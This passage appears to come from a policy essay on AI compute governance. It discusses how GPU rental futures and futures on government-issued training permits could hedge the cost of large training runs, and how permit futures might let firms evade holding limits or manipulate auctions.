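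The contracts could still be useful to developers. The rent of an H100 rose by 63% in one month, according to Ornn figures quoted by Semafor. A training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 694 million chip-hours, which is the amount 950,000 CME contracts would cover. If the rent rose from $3 to $4 an hour, the bill would rise from about $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion, and contracts bought at $3 would pay the developer the difference.

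Chip futures would not help a developer get 100 permits. If it failed to find them, it could not train its model, despite the profit on its futures. Permit and chip prices could also move in opposite directions, because a tighter cap would make permits more expensive and reduce demand for training chips. A developer that bought chip futures to protect itself against expensive permits might then pay more for permits and lose money on the futures.

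An exchange could also offer futures on the permits themselves. These would be easier to price than chip rents, because the government's registry and auctions would supply reliable data. They would help a developer fix the cost of a run a year in advance, but they could also let a company get around the holding limit. It could own few permits and hold contracts for delivery of hundreds, so the regulator would have to count both toward the limit. Even if the contracts settled in cash, a company with a large position could profit by bidding up the price at a permit auction, which would raise costs for every other developer.
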